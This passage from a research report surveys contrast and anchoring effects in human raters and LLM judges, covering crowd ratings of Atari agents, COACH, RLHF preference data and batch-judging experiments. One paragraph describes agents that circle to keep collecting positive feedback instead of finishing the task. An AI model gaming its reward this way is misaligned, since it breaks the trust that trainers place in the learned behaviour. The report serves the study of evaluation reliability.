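The training algorithms above take the reward as given. But when a person supplies the reward, it may already reflect a comparison with what that person saw before. Investors and speed daters provide some of the best evidence that such comparisons matter outside the laboratory.

### Earnings news and speed dating

In *A Tough Act to Follow*, Hartzmark and Shue (2017) studied 75,897 earnings announcements by US companies from 1984 to 2013. They measured each company's surprise as its announced earnings minus analysts' median forecast, divided by its share price. They then tested whether the return on its shares depended on the surprises large companies had announced the previous trading day. When those surprises were in the best tenth rather than the worst, the return was about 0.55 percentage points lower for the same earnings news. The average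 return around an announcement was only 0.18%.

Real information in one company's good news is unlikely to explain the price differences for companies that report the next day. If it did, the second company's price should have moved as soon as the first one reported, and it did not. A delayed response to real information should also last, but these differences disappeared within 50 trading days. Surprises from two or three days earlier had no significant effect. Companies usually schedule their announcements weeks ahead, so few could have arranged to follow a poor result.

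Some contrast in animals may come from their expectations about the future. Hartzmark and Shue argue that investors instead misjudge earnings news once they see it. Their evidence is that prices moved only after the second company had announced its earnings. The size of the bias did not depend significantly on whether that company's own surprise was good or bad, which is the pattern that would result from subtracting a fixed fraction of the previous day's surprise from the current one.

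Bhargava and Fisman (2014) found in *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions* that speed daters were less likely to say yes to someone if the previous partner had been attractive. Only recent partners had this effect. If people were instead limiting how many partners they accepted, or learning how attractive the other participants were, partners from much earlier in the evening should have mattered too. The effect came almost entirely from men, was strongest for moderately attractive partners, and weakened somewhat with experience.

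### Rating a game-playing agent

Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, tested for contrast effects in human ratings of reinforcement-learning agents. They ran six randomized trials with 150 crowd workers each. Each worker watched two videos of agents playing an Atari game and rated each performance from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). One group first watched a weak agent, which scored about 10% of the highest score a leading algorithm could reach, and another first watched a strong agent, which scored 100%. The second video, the target, usually showed an agent that scored 40% to 60% of that maximum.

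A control group watched two middling agents, and the researchers used its ratings of the first video as the undistorted value of the target. The other groups rated the target second. In all three games (Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout), workers rated it higher after a weak agent and lower after a strong one. A general tendency to become stricter or more lenient would have moved both ratings in the same direction.

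The table converts the published test statistics to probabilities. The middle column gives the chance that a randomly chosen worker from the weak-first group rated the target higher than a randomly chosen control worker did. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen worker from the strong-first group rated it lower than a control worker did. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means no effect.

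| Trial | Higher after a weak agent | Lower after a strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Beam Rider | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Breakout | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Pong, score visible | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Pong, target from 60% of the way through training | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Pong, target from 80% of the way through training | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The first three trials hid the game score, because people who train agents often have no such objective measure. Showing the score in Pong did not remove the contrast. The effect of a weak agent remained strong, while the effect of a strong agent shrank and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07).

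The researchers also varied how much of its training the target agent in Pong had completed. They found a contrast effect at 40% (the original Pong trial) and 60%, but no significant difference among the groups at 80% (p = 0.24). They suggest that by then workers could hardly tell the target from the strong agent. This does not explain why the weak agent also had little effect. Perhaps the target's ratings were already so high that they had little room to rise.

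These results have some weaknesses. The comparisons included 658 of the 900 workers after the researchers removed those who had answered questions about the task wrongly. Some of the reported p-values also look too small for the published statistics. For the strong-first group in Beam Rider, the paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, but a standard approximation gives one between about 0.01 and 0.05. The consistent direction of the effect is stronger evidence than any single p-value.

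The ratings also cannot show whether workers saw the play differently or used the scale differently. After watching an expert, a worker might see the same mistakes as before but call the performance "poor" instead of "average". Either change affects an agent that receives the rating as its reward. The choice of remedy depends on which change occurred, because a side-by-side comparison can correct a shift in the scale but not a change in perception.

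### Simulating a trainer who becomes stricter

Ramesh and colleagues then estimated how much damage contrast could do in training. Their simulated trainer took the game's own reward, R_e, and gave the agent

R_h = L(C) · R_e

Here C is the agent's highest score so far, and L is a multiplier that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as C rises. In Pong, which also has negative rewards, penalties grew as the agent improved.

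The multiplier fell either linearly or exponentially. It changed either once halfway through training, every 2 million steps, or each time the agent set a new record. The table gives the average score over the last million of 10 million steps.

| Change in the multiplier | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no contrast) | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Once, linear | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
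| Once, exponential | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Every 2 million steps, linear | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1,107.0 |
| Every 2 million steps, exponential | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| Every record, linear | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
| Every record, exponential | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

The paper's headline result, that contrast reduces performance by up to 98%, comes from Breakout with an exponential fall. Milder schedules often did not reduce performance. With a single linear change, agents scored higher than the baseline in all four games, including 40.9 against 24.2 in Breakout. The table gives only averages, so some of these gains may be chance differences between training runs. Smaller rewards also produce smaller updates, which may have made learning more stable late in training.

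The paper concludes that infrequent changes have little effect, but this is true only of some linear schedules. A single exponential change reduced the Breakout score to 0.4.

A constant multiplier would leave the best policy unchanged, so the damage must come from the way changes in the multiplier affect learning. The agents used an actor-critic algorithm. Its critic estimates the value of each state, and its actor adjusts the policy according to whether results are better or worse than that estimate. If an agent reliably earns 10, the critic expects 10. When the multiplier drops to 0.5, the same play earns 5 and the error is −5. Updates then make good actions less likely until the critic learns to expect 5. If the multiplier changes at every record, each new record can set learning back again. If it approaches zero, the reward also becomes too small to learn from.

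The simulated reward never recovers, because the highest score so far cannot fall. In the experiment, however, a weak performance raised the next rating. A more symmetrical trainer might subtract 20% of the previous episode's score from the current one, roughly the relative weight of the previous face in the attractiveness study described earlier. An agent that reached a score of 40 and stayed there would then keep receiving 40 − 8 = 32, whereas the simulated trainer takes away nearly all of a steady reward. If the agent dropped to 10, it would receive 2 and then, if it scored 10 again, 8.

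The experiment shows that one performance can shift the rating of the next, and the simulation shows that certain shrinking rewards can ruin training. Neither shows that real trainers' rewards shrink in this way. The closest evidence is from Isbell and Shelton. According to Ramesh and colleagues, they found that users' rewards to an agent fell exponentially as it improved. But users may reward an agent less because they are tired or think it no longer needs encouragement.

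### Feedback as an advantage

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that if trainers reward an agent less once it no longer needs encouragement, their feedback is informative, and it is a mistake to treat it as a fixed reward. They asked crowd workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. After each step, workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (generous reward).

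The researchers programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In its first two attempts, it walked through the green squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third attempt, the dog took the roundabout route in every group. The table gives the average feedback on the first step of that attempt.

| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback |
|---|---|
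| Through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Best route | −10.8 |

Workers rewarded the roundabout route when it was an improvement on the previous route and punished it otherwise. Feedback after the best route did not differ significantly from feedback after the roundabout route, whereas a simple contrast effect would have made ratings lowest after the best route. The experiment also cannot show whether workers deliberately encouraged progress or thought the route looked better after a worse one.

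MacGlashan and colleagues propose interpreting this kind of feedback as an advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the one worth 2, the action worth 5 has an advantage of about +3. Once the agent has learned to take the one worth 10, the advantage of the action worth 5 is about −5. The advantage of the best action, meanwhile, has fallen to about zero. Trainers who give feedback of this kind will therefore first praise and later punish the same mediocre action, and will gradually stop praising behaviour that the agent has mastered.

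Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the parameters of the policy by

α · f · ∇log π(a)

where f is the person's feedback on action a and α is the learning rate. This is the REINFORCE update with the feedback in place of the reward. If the feedback equals the true advantage, the algorithm converges on a policy that small changes cannot improve.

Additive contrast need not harm an agent trained with COACH, because V(s) works as a baseline. A trainer who has just watched an excellent episode may subtract 5 from all feedback in the next one, but if that shift does not depend on the action, it only adds noise.

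People respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, so the practical version also applies feedback to an action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and, to a lesser extent, to the actions before it. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned each behaviour in less than two minutes.

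The researchers compared COACH with TAMER, an algorithm that treats feedback as examples of a fixed reward function and chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. TAMER learned three of the five behaviours. The researchers also constructed a case in which praise made TAMER unlearn a correct action. They first gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after one more reward for doing so, it moved forward. This single reward was smaller than the earlier combined rewards, so it lowered the predicted value of staying still. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

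The robot's trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary users. The theory also requires trainers to judge actions against what the agent currently does, which they can only estimate by watching it.

Even accurate advantages cannot be used to rank agents, because a flawless agent receives feedback near zero while a poor one that has begun to improve receives praise. Ranking the two by total feedback would put the worse agent first.

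Treating feedback as reward causes a further problem in tasks that end. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that trainers tend to give more positive than negative feedback. An agent that values future reward can therefore earn more by going in circles and collecting praise than by reaching the goal, which ends the episode. A bonus at every step causes the same problem. Contrast could worsen this problem by making trainers more generous after a poor performance.

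Earlier systems avoided the problem by giving little weight to future feedback, and TAMER gives it none. Knox and Stone found that letting a simple task continue after the agent reached the goal reduced the problem and sometimes solved it. An agent could then learn successfully from human feedback while planning ahead.

### What side-by-side comparison removes

Developers of language models usually collect preferences by showing a person two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

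1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

When a rater compares two responses, only the difference between their scores matters. If an excellent response to the previous prompt makes the rater lower both scores by 1, the two changes cancel. Comparing responses therefore removes the kind of drift in a rater's scale that could explain the Atari ratings.

Pairwise comparison does not remove contrast between the two responses. Suppose an average response has a value of 0 and a rater subtracts 20% of the first response's value from the second. If the responses are worth 2.0 and 2.3 and the better one comes second, the rater values it at 2.3 − 0.4 = 1.9 and prefers the first. If the better one comes first, it also wins. Randomizing the order would therefore split the votes evenly and hide the real difference. With two poor responses, worth −2.0 and −2.3, whichever came second would win. If the gap in value were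 larger than the distortion, the rater would prefer the better response in either order.

Comparing two responses to the same prompt does not show how either compares with responses to other prompts. As with the paired options earlier, choosing a response scored 18 over one scored 15 on one prompt, and 24 over 21 on another, does not show whether the 21 is better than the 18, because adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The reward model has to estimate differences between prompts by generalizing from the text. Training methods that subtract the mean reward for each prompt, such as GRPO, discard these differences anyway.

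Ratings and comparisons can also disagree. Psychologists have known since 1971 that people may choose one option over another and still rate the rejected option higher. Such reversals suggest that people partly construct their preferences in response to the question.

### Measured inconsistency in preference data

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of constructed preferences in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, which contains ratings of conversations with language models, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They selected 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of identical material differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as "non-attitudes" (answers from people with no real opinion) and 14 as constructed preferences.

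In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. Because there were only three pairs, the 16.7% figure may not represent preference data in general.

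Less consistent raters also judged prompts to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results in one direction instead of cancelling out. The scale could explain part of this relationship, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

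Contrast with the previous item could cause some of this inconsistency, but these tests detect any change in a person's answers, so they cannot isolate contrast. Inattention could also contribute, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that it explains everything, because the inconsistency also appeared in people who passed attention checks. They note that the problem extends to language models that replace human raters, since developers also treat the models' judgements as stable measurements.

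### Interfaces that change the comparison

How a question is asked can change people's reference point even when their goals stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the rewards in a simple delivery game, then asked them to choose between short stretches of play. A vehicle lost 1 point per move and gained 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

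Two ways to judge a stretch of play are by its partial return (the points earned during it) and by its regret (how far it falls short of the best possible play). Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination, so the best possible total is 45. In one stretch, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, earning −1 but ending eight moves away. In the other, it makes three moves towards the destination and earns −3.

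| Stretch | Partial return | Best total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away, with two coins | −1 | −1 + 42 = 41 | 4 |
| Towards the destination | −3 | −3 + 48 = 45 | 0 |

The first stretch has the higher partial return, but the second has the lower regret. An algorithm that assumes people judge by one of these measures can learn the wrong reward function if they judge by the other.

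Showing people either measure beside the stretches moved their choices towards it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because a real system would not know the reward function needed to calculate the measures. Training people to use one of the measures also worked. Choices from people trained to use regret led to good learned behaviour more often than choices from untrained people, but training in partial return did not have this benefit.

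After training on the delivery game, people judged a different game, and only the training in partial return still had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that learning about regret and then a second game tired people out. Changing only the question also helped in some settings, but not on every measure. These experiments show that an interface can influence which comparison people make, but they did not test whether it can stop the previous item from affecting the next judgement.

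### Rater state as a hypothesis

Fatigue or distress might change which responses raters prefer, as well as make their judgements less consistent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Side-by-side comparison would not remove this bias, because the bias would raise one response's score more than the other's.

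In their model, a fraction f of the judgements comes from raters in an altered state, which changes the probability of choosing a certain kind of response by δ. The overall probability then changes by fδ. If 20% of judgements shift by 15 percentage points, a choice that would have been evenly split becomes 53% to 47%. A reward model that fits this split exactly gives the favoured response an extra score of

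log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12

Later training can amplify this small difference. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. If λ is the strength of this penalty, training that reaches the optimum multiplies the odds of the favoured response over the other by e^(0.12/λ). With λ = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 3.3.

More data would not remove a shift that affects many raters in the same direction. Raters who share an employer and working conditions may also make correlated judgements, which makes the shift harder to measure. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters provide only as much independent information as about 48.

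All these numbers are illustrations. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate harmful content, and nobody has shown that such strain changes preferences between language-model responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether raters' choices drift within a session or after they see distressing material. The hypothesis would lose support if choices stayed stable after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the rating instructions. Testing the effect of exposure directly requires records for individual raters, which AI companies rarely publish.

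## Contrast and anchoring in AI judges

Developers often use a language model as the rater. A program sends this AI judge a prompt with the task, the output to assess and a rubric that describes what each score means, then reads a score or verdict from the reply. A training program can use the score as the reward, for instance as R in the GRPO formula. Developers can also average the scores to rank models, or reject outputs that score below a pass mark.

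If the judge scores each output in a separate request, one output cannot affect the score of the next, because the prompt contains no earlier outputs. But separate scores are noisy. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated the same responses ten times, and at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent rating. Averaging several scores for each response helps. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored four responses to each question separately and gave the best one the top score 71.7% of the time with one score per response, and 81.5% with the mean of eight.

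Scoring a batch of outputs in one prompt is cheaper because the instructions appear only once, but the judge then has its earlier verdicts in context when it scores each new output. The same can happen with a single output if the judge rates it on several criteria at once. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) use one request per criterion to avoid halo effects, in which the impression of one quality affects the ratings of others.

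### Fewer acceptances after an acceptance

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, tested whether verdicts in a batch affect each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Each batch presented all 30 in a random order, which was the same for all three judges, and the judge accepted or rejected them one by one. This gave 6,000 verdicts per judge.

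Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance, a difference of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

Factors other than contrast also affect this gap. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after an acceptance, the next proposal is drawn from a pool with one fewer good candidate. By this report's own calculation, this alone could produce a gap of up to 1/29, or 3.4 percentage points. Differences between batches have the opposite effect, because a judge that is lenient throughout a batch produces runs of acceptances.

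Li and Ding's statistical model separates these influences. It gives the probability of acceptance as

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + C)))

where θ is the proposal's own quality as the judge rates it, and C is a shift that depends on the context:

C = β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + β₃Y₃ + γF + u

Y₁ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it rejected it. Y₂ and Y₃ are defined the same way for the two proposals before that. F is 1 for the first proposal in the batch and 0 otherwise, and u is the judge's leniency in that batch.

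The coefficient on the previous verdict, β₁, was negative for all three judges. For Gemini it was about −0.53, and verdicts before the previous one had no clear effect. For GPT-5.4-mini, the verdict three proposals back also had an effect. For Claude, each of the last three verdicts had an effect, with coefficients of about −1.06, −0.38 and −0.31.

The effect is largest for borderline proposals. In a batch of average leniency, a proposal that Gemini would accept 70% of the time after a rejection has a 58% chance after an acceptance. A proposal that starts at 95% falls only to 92%. With Claude's coefficients, the 70% proposal falls to 45% after one acceptance and 29% after three in a row.

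To check the model, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches and compared them with simulations from the fitted models. Of 36 measured probabilities, such as how often an acceptance followed a rejection, 34 fell within the 95% prediction intervals. The model therefore describes these judges well on this task. The coefficients may differ for other tasks, and perhaps for more expensive models, since all three judges come from their makers' cheaper lines.

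Being listed first can affect an AI judge's verdict more than the previous verdict does. Li and Ding used Claude's coefficients for these two effects to simulate verdicts on six equally good proposals. The simulated judge accepted the first proposal 91% of the time, the second 42% and the others 51% to 54%. If a training program used such verdicts as rewards and always listed responses in the same order, the agent would get more reward for whatever tended to come first.

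### Ranking items and comparing groups

The usual remedy is to shuffle the order many times and average each item's verdicts, which works for finding the best item. Over many shuffles, every item appears in nearly the same mix of positions and after nearly the same mix of earlier verdicts, and a better item is more likely to be accepted in any given context. The mixes differ slightly because no item can follow itself, so Li and Ding's proof requires the best item to have a minimum lead. With Gemini's coefficient and 30 items, that lead is about 2.3 percentage points in acceptance rate.

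Averages can mislead a developer who is comparing two groups of items, such as the outputs of two models. Suppose each model produces two outputs, and earlier verdicts have no effect on later ones.

| Model | Quality θ of its outputs | Mean quality | Acceptance rates | Mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 4 | 2 | 50% and 98% | 74% |
| B | 2 and 2 | 2 | 88% and 88% | 88% |

The models have the same mean quality, but B appears 14 points better. Acceptance rates cannot exceed 100%, so A's excellent output gains little from being far above the threshold. Raising that output's quality from 4 to 5 would give A the higher mean quality, but its mean acceptance rate would still be only 75%. When outputs are poor, the error favors A instead. If every quality in the table were 4 lower, A would have a mean acceptance rate of 26% and B 12%.

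For two groups with the same mean quality μ and symmetric spreads, Li and Ding show that the error is approximately

½π″(μ)(s_A² − s_B²)

Here π(θ) is the average acceptance rate of an item of quality θ, π″ measures how sharply the curve of π bends, and s² is the variance of quality within a group. In the example, the formula gives −16 points, close to the exact value of −14. Contrast changes the size of the error by moving items along the curve, but the error would exist without contrast.

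More data makes the mistake more convincing. In one simulation, two groups of 15 items had equal mean quality but different spreads. The more varied group had the better simple average in 83.1% of runs with 30 batches and 98.1% with 150. A standard significance test, which should give a false positive 5% of the time, gave one in 18.1% of runs with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150.

Li and Ding's estimator fits together the qualities, the effects of earlier verdicts and the batch differences, then compares the groups' mean fitted qualities. A standard test using this estimator had a false-alarm rate between 3.8% and 5.5%. With 150 batches, the rate was still 5.5% when the simulated judge's memory extended to three items but the model included only the last verdict.

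Balanced ordering removes some of the chance variation that comes from shuffling items. A Williams square is a balanced set of orders in which each item appears once in every position and once directly after every other item, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB for four items. When Li and Ding used simple averages to pick the best of six items, balancing raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points with Claude's coefficients and made no clear difference with Gemini's. It did not reduce the group error, since the simple average still favoured the more varied group in 98.5% of runs.

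Whether the simple average is wrong depends on what the developer wants to know. Li and Ding define a group's quality as the mean of θ. A developer who wants to know how often a model's outputs will pass should use the acceptance rate, and B is better by that measure. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for each acceptance also maximizes the acceptance rate, so it would prefer B's consistency to A's mixture.

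The estimator also works poorly on items that always get the same verdict, because the data then set no upper or lower limit on θ. Li and Ding had to add an assumption about plausible values when they applied the estimator to real data. The judges decided whether the terms in each of 30 pairs of statistical terms were meaningfully related. One statistical method had found half of the pairs and a rival method the other half, and human evaluators had favoured the first method.

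| Judge | Simple average | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Agrees with the human evaluation | Agrees |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Inconclusive | Agrees |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Significantly favours the other method | Inconclusive |

The fitted model did better, but this is a single comparison, and the human evaluation comes from an earlier paper by Li that introduced the favoured method.

### Contrast in quality or balancing of verdicts

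A judge might accept less often after an acceptance because the next proposal looks worse beside a good one, or because the judge is keeping its verdicts balanced, as if only a certain share of proposals could pass. Li and Ding's model cannot distinguish these explanations, because C includes the previous verdict but not the previous proposal's quality. Good proposals usually get accepted, so the coefficient on the previous verdict may partly reflect that quality.

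Huang and colleagues separated the two effects in people's ratings of faces, and found that ratings shifted away from the previous face but toward the previous rating. AI judges could have both tendencies and still produce a negative β₁, if the previous item's quality had a stronger effect than its rating.

An analyst could get a first answer from Li and Ding's existing data. Borderline proposals were accepted in some of the 200 batches and rejected in others, so adding the previous proposal's θ to the model would show which coefficient stays negative. The result would not be conclusive, because a judge may accept a borderline proposal when it rates that proposal's quality more highly.

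An experiment would have to set the verdict on the earlier proposal independently of that proposal's quality. Researchers could show the judge either a better or a worse proposal before a fixed target, with both close enough to the acceptance threshold for either verdict to be believable. They would write a randomly chosen verdict on the first proposal into the judge's record, then ask whether it would accept the target. The table gives illustrative acceptance rates for the target, using the 70% and 58% from Gemini's example.

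| Previous proposal | Recorded verdict | If the judge balances verdicts | If quality causes contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Accept | 58% | 58% |
| Better | Reject | 70% | 58% |
| Weaker | Accept | 58% | 70% |
| Weaker | Reject | 70% | 70% |

A further condition could show the judge the previous proposal without its verdict, which should remove verdict balancing but keep the contrast in quality. Telling the judge that any number of proposals may pass would test whether it assumes a quota.

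The remedy depends on the answer. Hiding earlier verdicts would be enough to stop a judge from balancing them, but preventing contrast with the earlier proposals would require judging each proposal in a separate request.

### Earlier scores for the same output

A judge may also see an earlier score for the output it is assessing. This happens when an agent revises a rejected draft and the program keeps the old score in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, using a scale from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality.

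Each judge scored every text under three conditions. The first prompt included no information about earlier attempts, and the second described the text as a revision. The third also included an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The text was the same in all three conditions, and because the prior score was random, it contained no information about the text's quality. The table compares the third condition with the first.

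| Judge | Change in score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. The prior scores were mostly lower than the texts deserved, so this drop moved the judges' scores towards them.

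All the prior scores were below the pass mark, so a judge that simply marked down work with a history of failure would also produce this table. Two follow-up tests with GPT-4.1 support different explanations. On a piece of creative writing, the score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 with the revision note and to 4.36 with a prior score, but a prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On a summary, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27, as anchoring on the number would predict.

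For the same summary, asking the judge for a step-by-step analysis increased the total drop from 0.43 to 0.63. Telling it to disregard earlier scores made the size of the prior score irrelevant, but the total drop was still 0.46.

A classification test gives clearer evidence of a pull towards the earlier judgement. GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three classes, including compliant and prohibited. For 219 messages, the researchers showed it a randomly chosen wrong label as the earlier result. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it gave that wrong label to 18.7% of the messages, up from 11.4%. General strictness cannot easily explain a shift towards a random label. In this test, the instruction to disregard earlier results did work, and accuracy under that instruction was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the label.

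In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider, models that return a choice or a score directly instead of writing text. The prompt stated that a previous automated evaluator had rated the text near the top or near the bottom of the scale. On all three tasks, all three models gave higher scores after the high rating than after the low one, by 0.8% to 19.1% of the length of the scale. This comparison doesn't show how much each rating moved the score by itself.

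### Scored examples and other changes to the prompt

Developers sometimes include a scored example answer in the prompt to show the judge how to use the scale. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), the example was another answer to the same question, labelled with a score from 1 to 5. When the label was from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to anchor on it, giving the new answer a similar score.

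An example labelled 5 did not have this strong pull and generally gave the best agreement with human scores. The label may not be the only reason, because the examples worth 5 came with the benchmarks, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the weaker ones for the experiment.

Lail and Markham showed GPT-5.4 a scored answer to a different question as an example. With one score per response, this raised its accuracy by about 1 to 2 percentage points, and a poor answer helped slightly more than a good one (73.8% against 72.4%). With eight scores per response, the poor answer made almost no difference (81.7%, against 81.5% without an example).

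These accuracy figures cannot show whether contrast or anchoring occurred. The judge saw the same example while scoring all four responses to a question, so raising or lowering every score equally would not change the winner. GRPO would also cancel an equal shift, but it would not cancel a shift that differed between responses, as could happen if each prompt contained a different prior score.

Some changes to the prompt shift scores without introducing any earlier value. Li and colleagues reordered the rubric or replaced the numerals 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals. This changed between 16% and 52% of scores, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Some of these score changes may be noise. The researchers set the judges' temperature to 0 to make the replies deterministic, but Lail and Markham found that GPT-5.4's scores still varied at that setting.

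Agrawal and Mamidi measured this noise by repeating identical requests. Perplexity Decider changed its choice between two jokes in only 0.08% of repeats. The researchers also told it that 80% of previous readers had preferred one of the jokes. When they switched which joke this claim favored, it changed its choice in 40.4% of pairs. A judge can therefore answer identical requests very consistently and still be easy to influence.

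Changes in presentation can also affect scores and rankings differently. A seven-level rubric lowered Jev's humour scores by 7.6% of the scale but left the texts in nearly the same order. Such a shift matters little for picking the best text, but it could push many texts below a fixed pass mark.

### What decides the direction

In these experiments, judges moved away from their own earlier verdicts on other items in a batch but towards an earlier judgement of the same text. Several also moved towards the score of another answer to the same question. This may be because an earlier score for the same text is normally evidence about its quality, whereas a verdict on a different proposal is not. The effect of shared nationality on gymnastics judges, mentioned at the start of the report, fits this explanation.

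Other differences between the studies could also explain the direction of the effect. Li and Ding's judges produced the earlier verdicts themselves and could only accept or reject, while the anchoring experiments supplied the earlier judgement and mostly used numerical scales. No judge was tested in both ways. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one judge the same high or low score in every condition and varying only whether the score belonged to the current text, another answer to the same question or an unrelated text. Repeating the test with the judge's own scores would show whether it matters who produced them.

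Anchoring and contrast can change the reward an agent in training gets for the same work. Suppose a first draft earns 2 out of 5 and the revision deserves 4.2. If the prompt includes the old score and GPT-4.1's average shift applies, the revision gets about 3.8 and fails. In a batch, a judge like Gemini is more likely to accept the same revision after someone else's rejected draft than after an accepted one. Scoring the revision in a separate request, without the old score, avoids both effects.

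## Testing and correcting an agent's preferences over outcomes

An observer who assumes that an agent stores absolute values can incorrectly infer the agent's utilities, the numbers that describe how much it values each outcome. The numbers below are original calculations unless credited to a source.

### A test with two equal options

A simple test uses two options that give the same reward. The agent learns about one option worth 20 alongside an option worth 10, and about another option worth 20 alongside an option worth 30. It then chooses between the two options worth 20 without feedback. An agent that stores absolute values has no reason to prefer either.

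Suppose instead that the agent mixes absolute and relative value, with a weight ω of 0.3 on relative value. On a scale from 10 to 30, both 20s have an absolute value of 0.5. The 20 that was the better of its pair has a relative value of 1, and the other has a relative value of 0. The agent's values are then:

- learned beside 10: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65
- learned beside 30: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35

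If the agent chooses by the softmax rule with β = 5, it picks the first option 82% of the time. An option that was the worse of its pair would need a reward of about 28.6 to match the favoured 20, since 0.7 × (28.6 − 10)/20 is about 0.65. In a test that offered 29 against the favoured 20, the agent would therefore choose correctly more often than not, even though its bias is equivalent to more than 8 points of reward.

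The 82% does not reveal ω by itself, because an agent with half the bias and twice the consistency (ω = 0.15 and β = 10) gives the same figure. A second choice separates the two quantities. The 10 and the 20 learned beside 30 were both the worse of their pairs, so their relative values cancel and only absolute value can favour the 20. The agent picks the 20 on 85% of trials. In log-odds, the two results are

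- equal options: βω = 1.5
- both the worse of their pairs: β(1 − ω)/2 = 1.75

Adding the first to twice the second gives β = 5, and ω is then 1.5/5 = 0.3.

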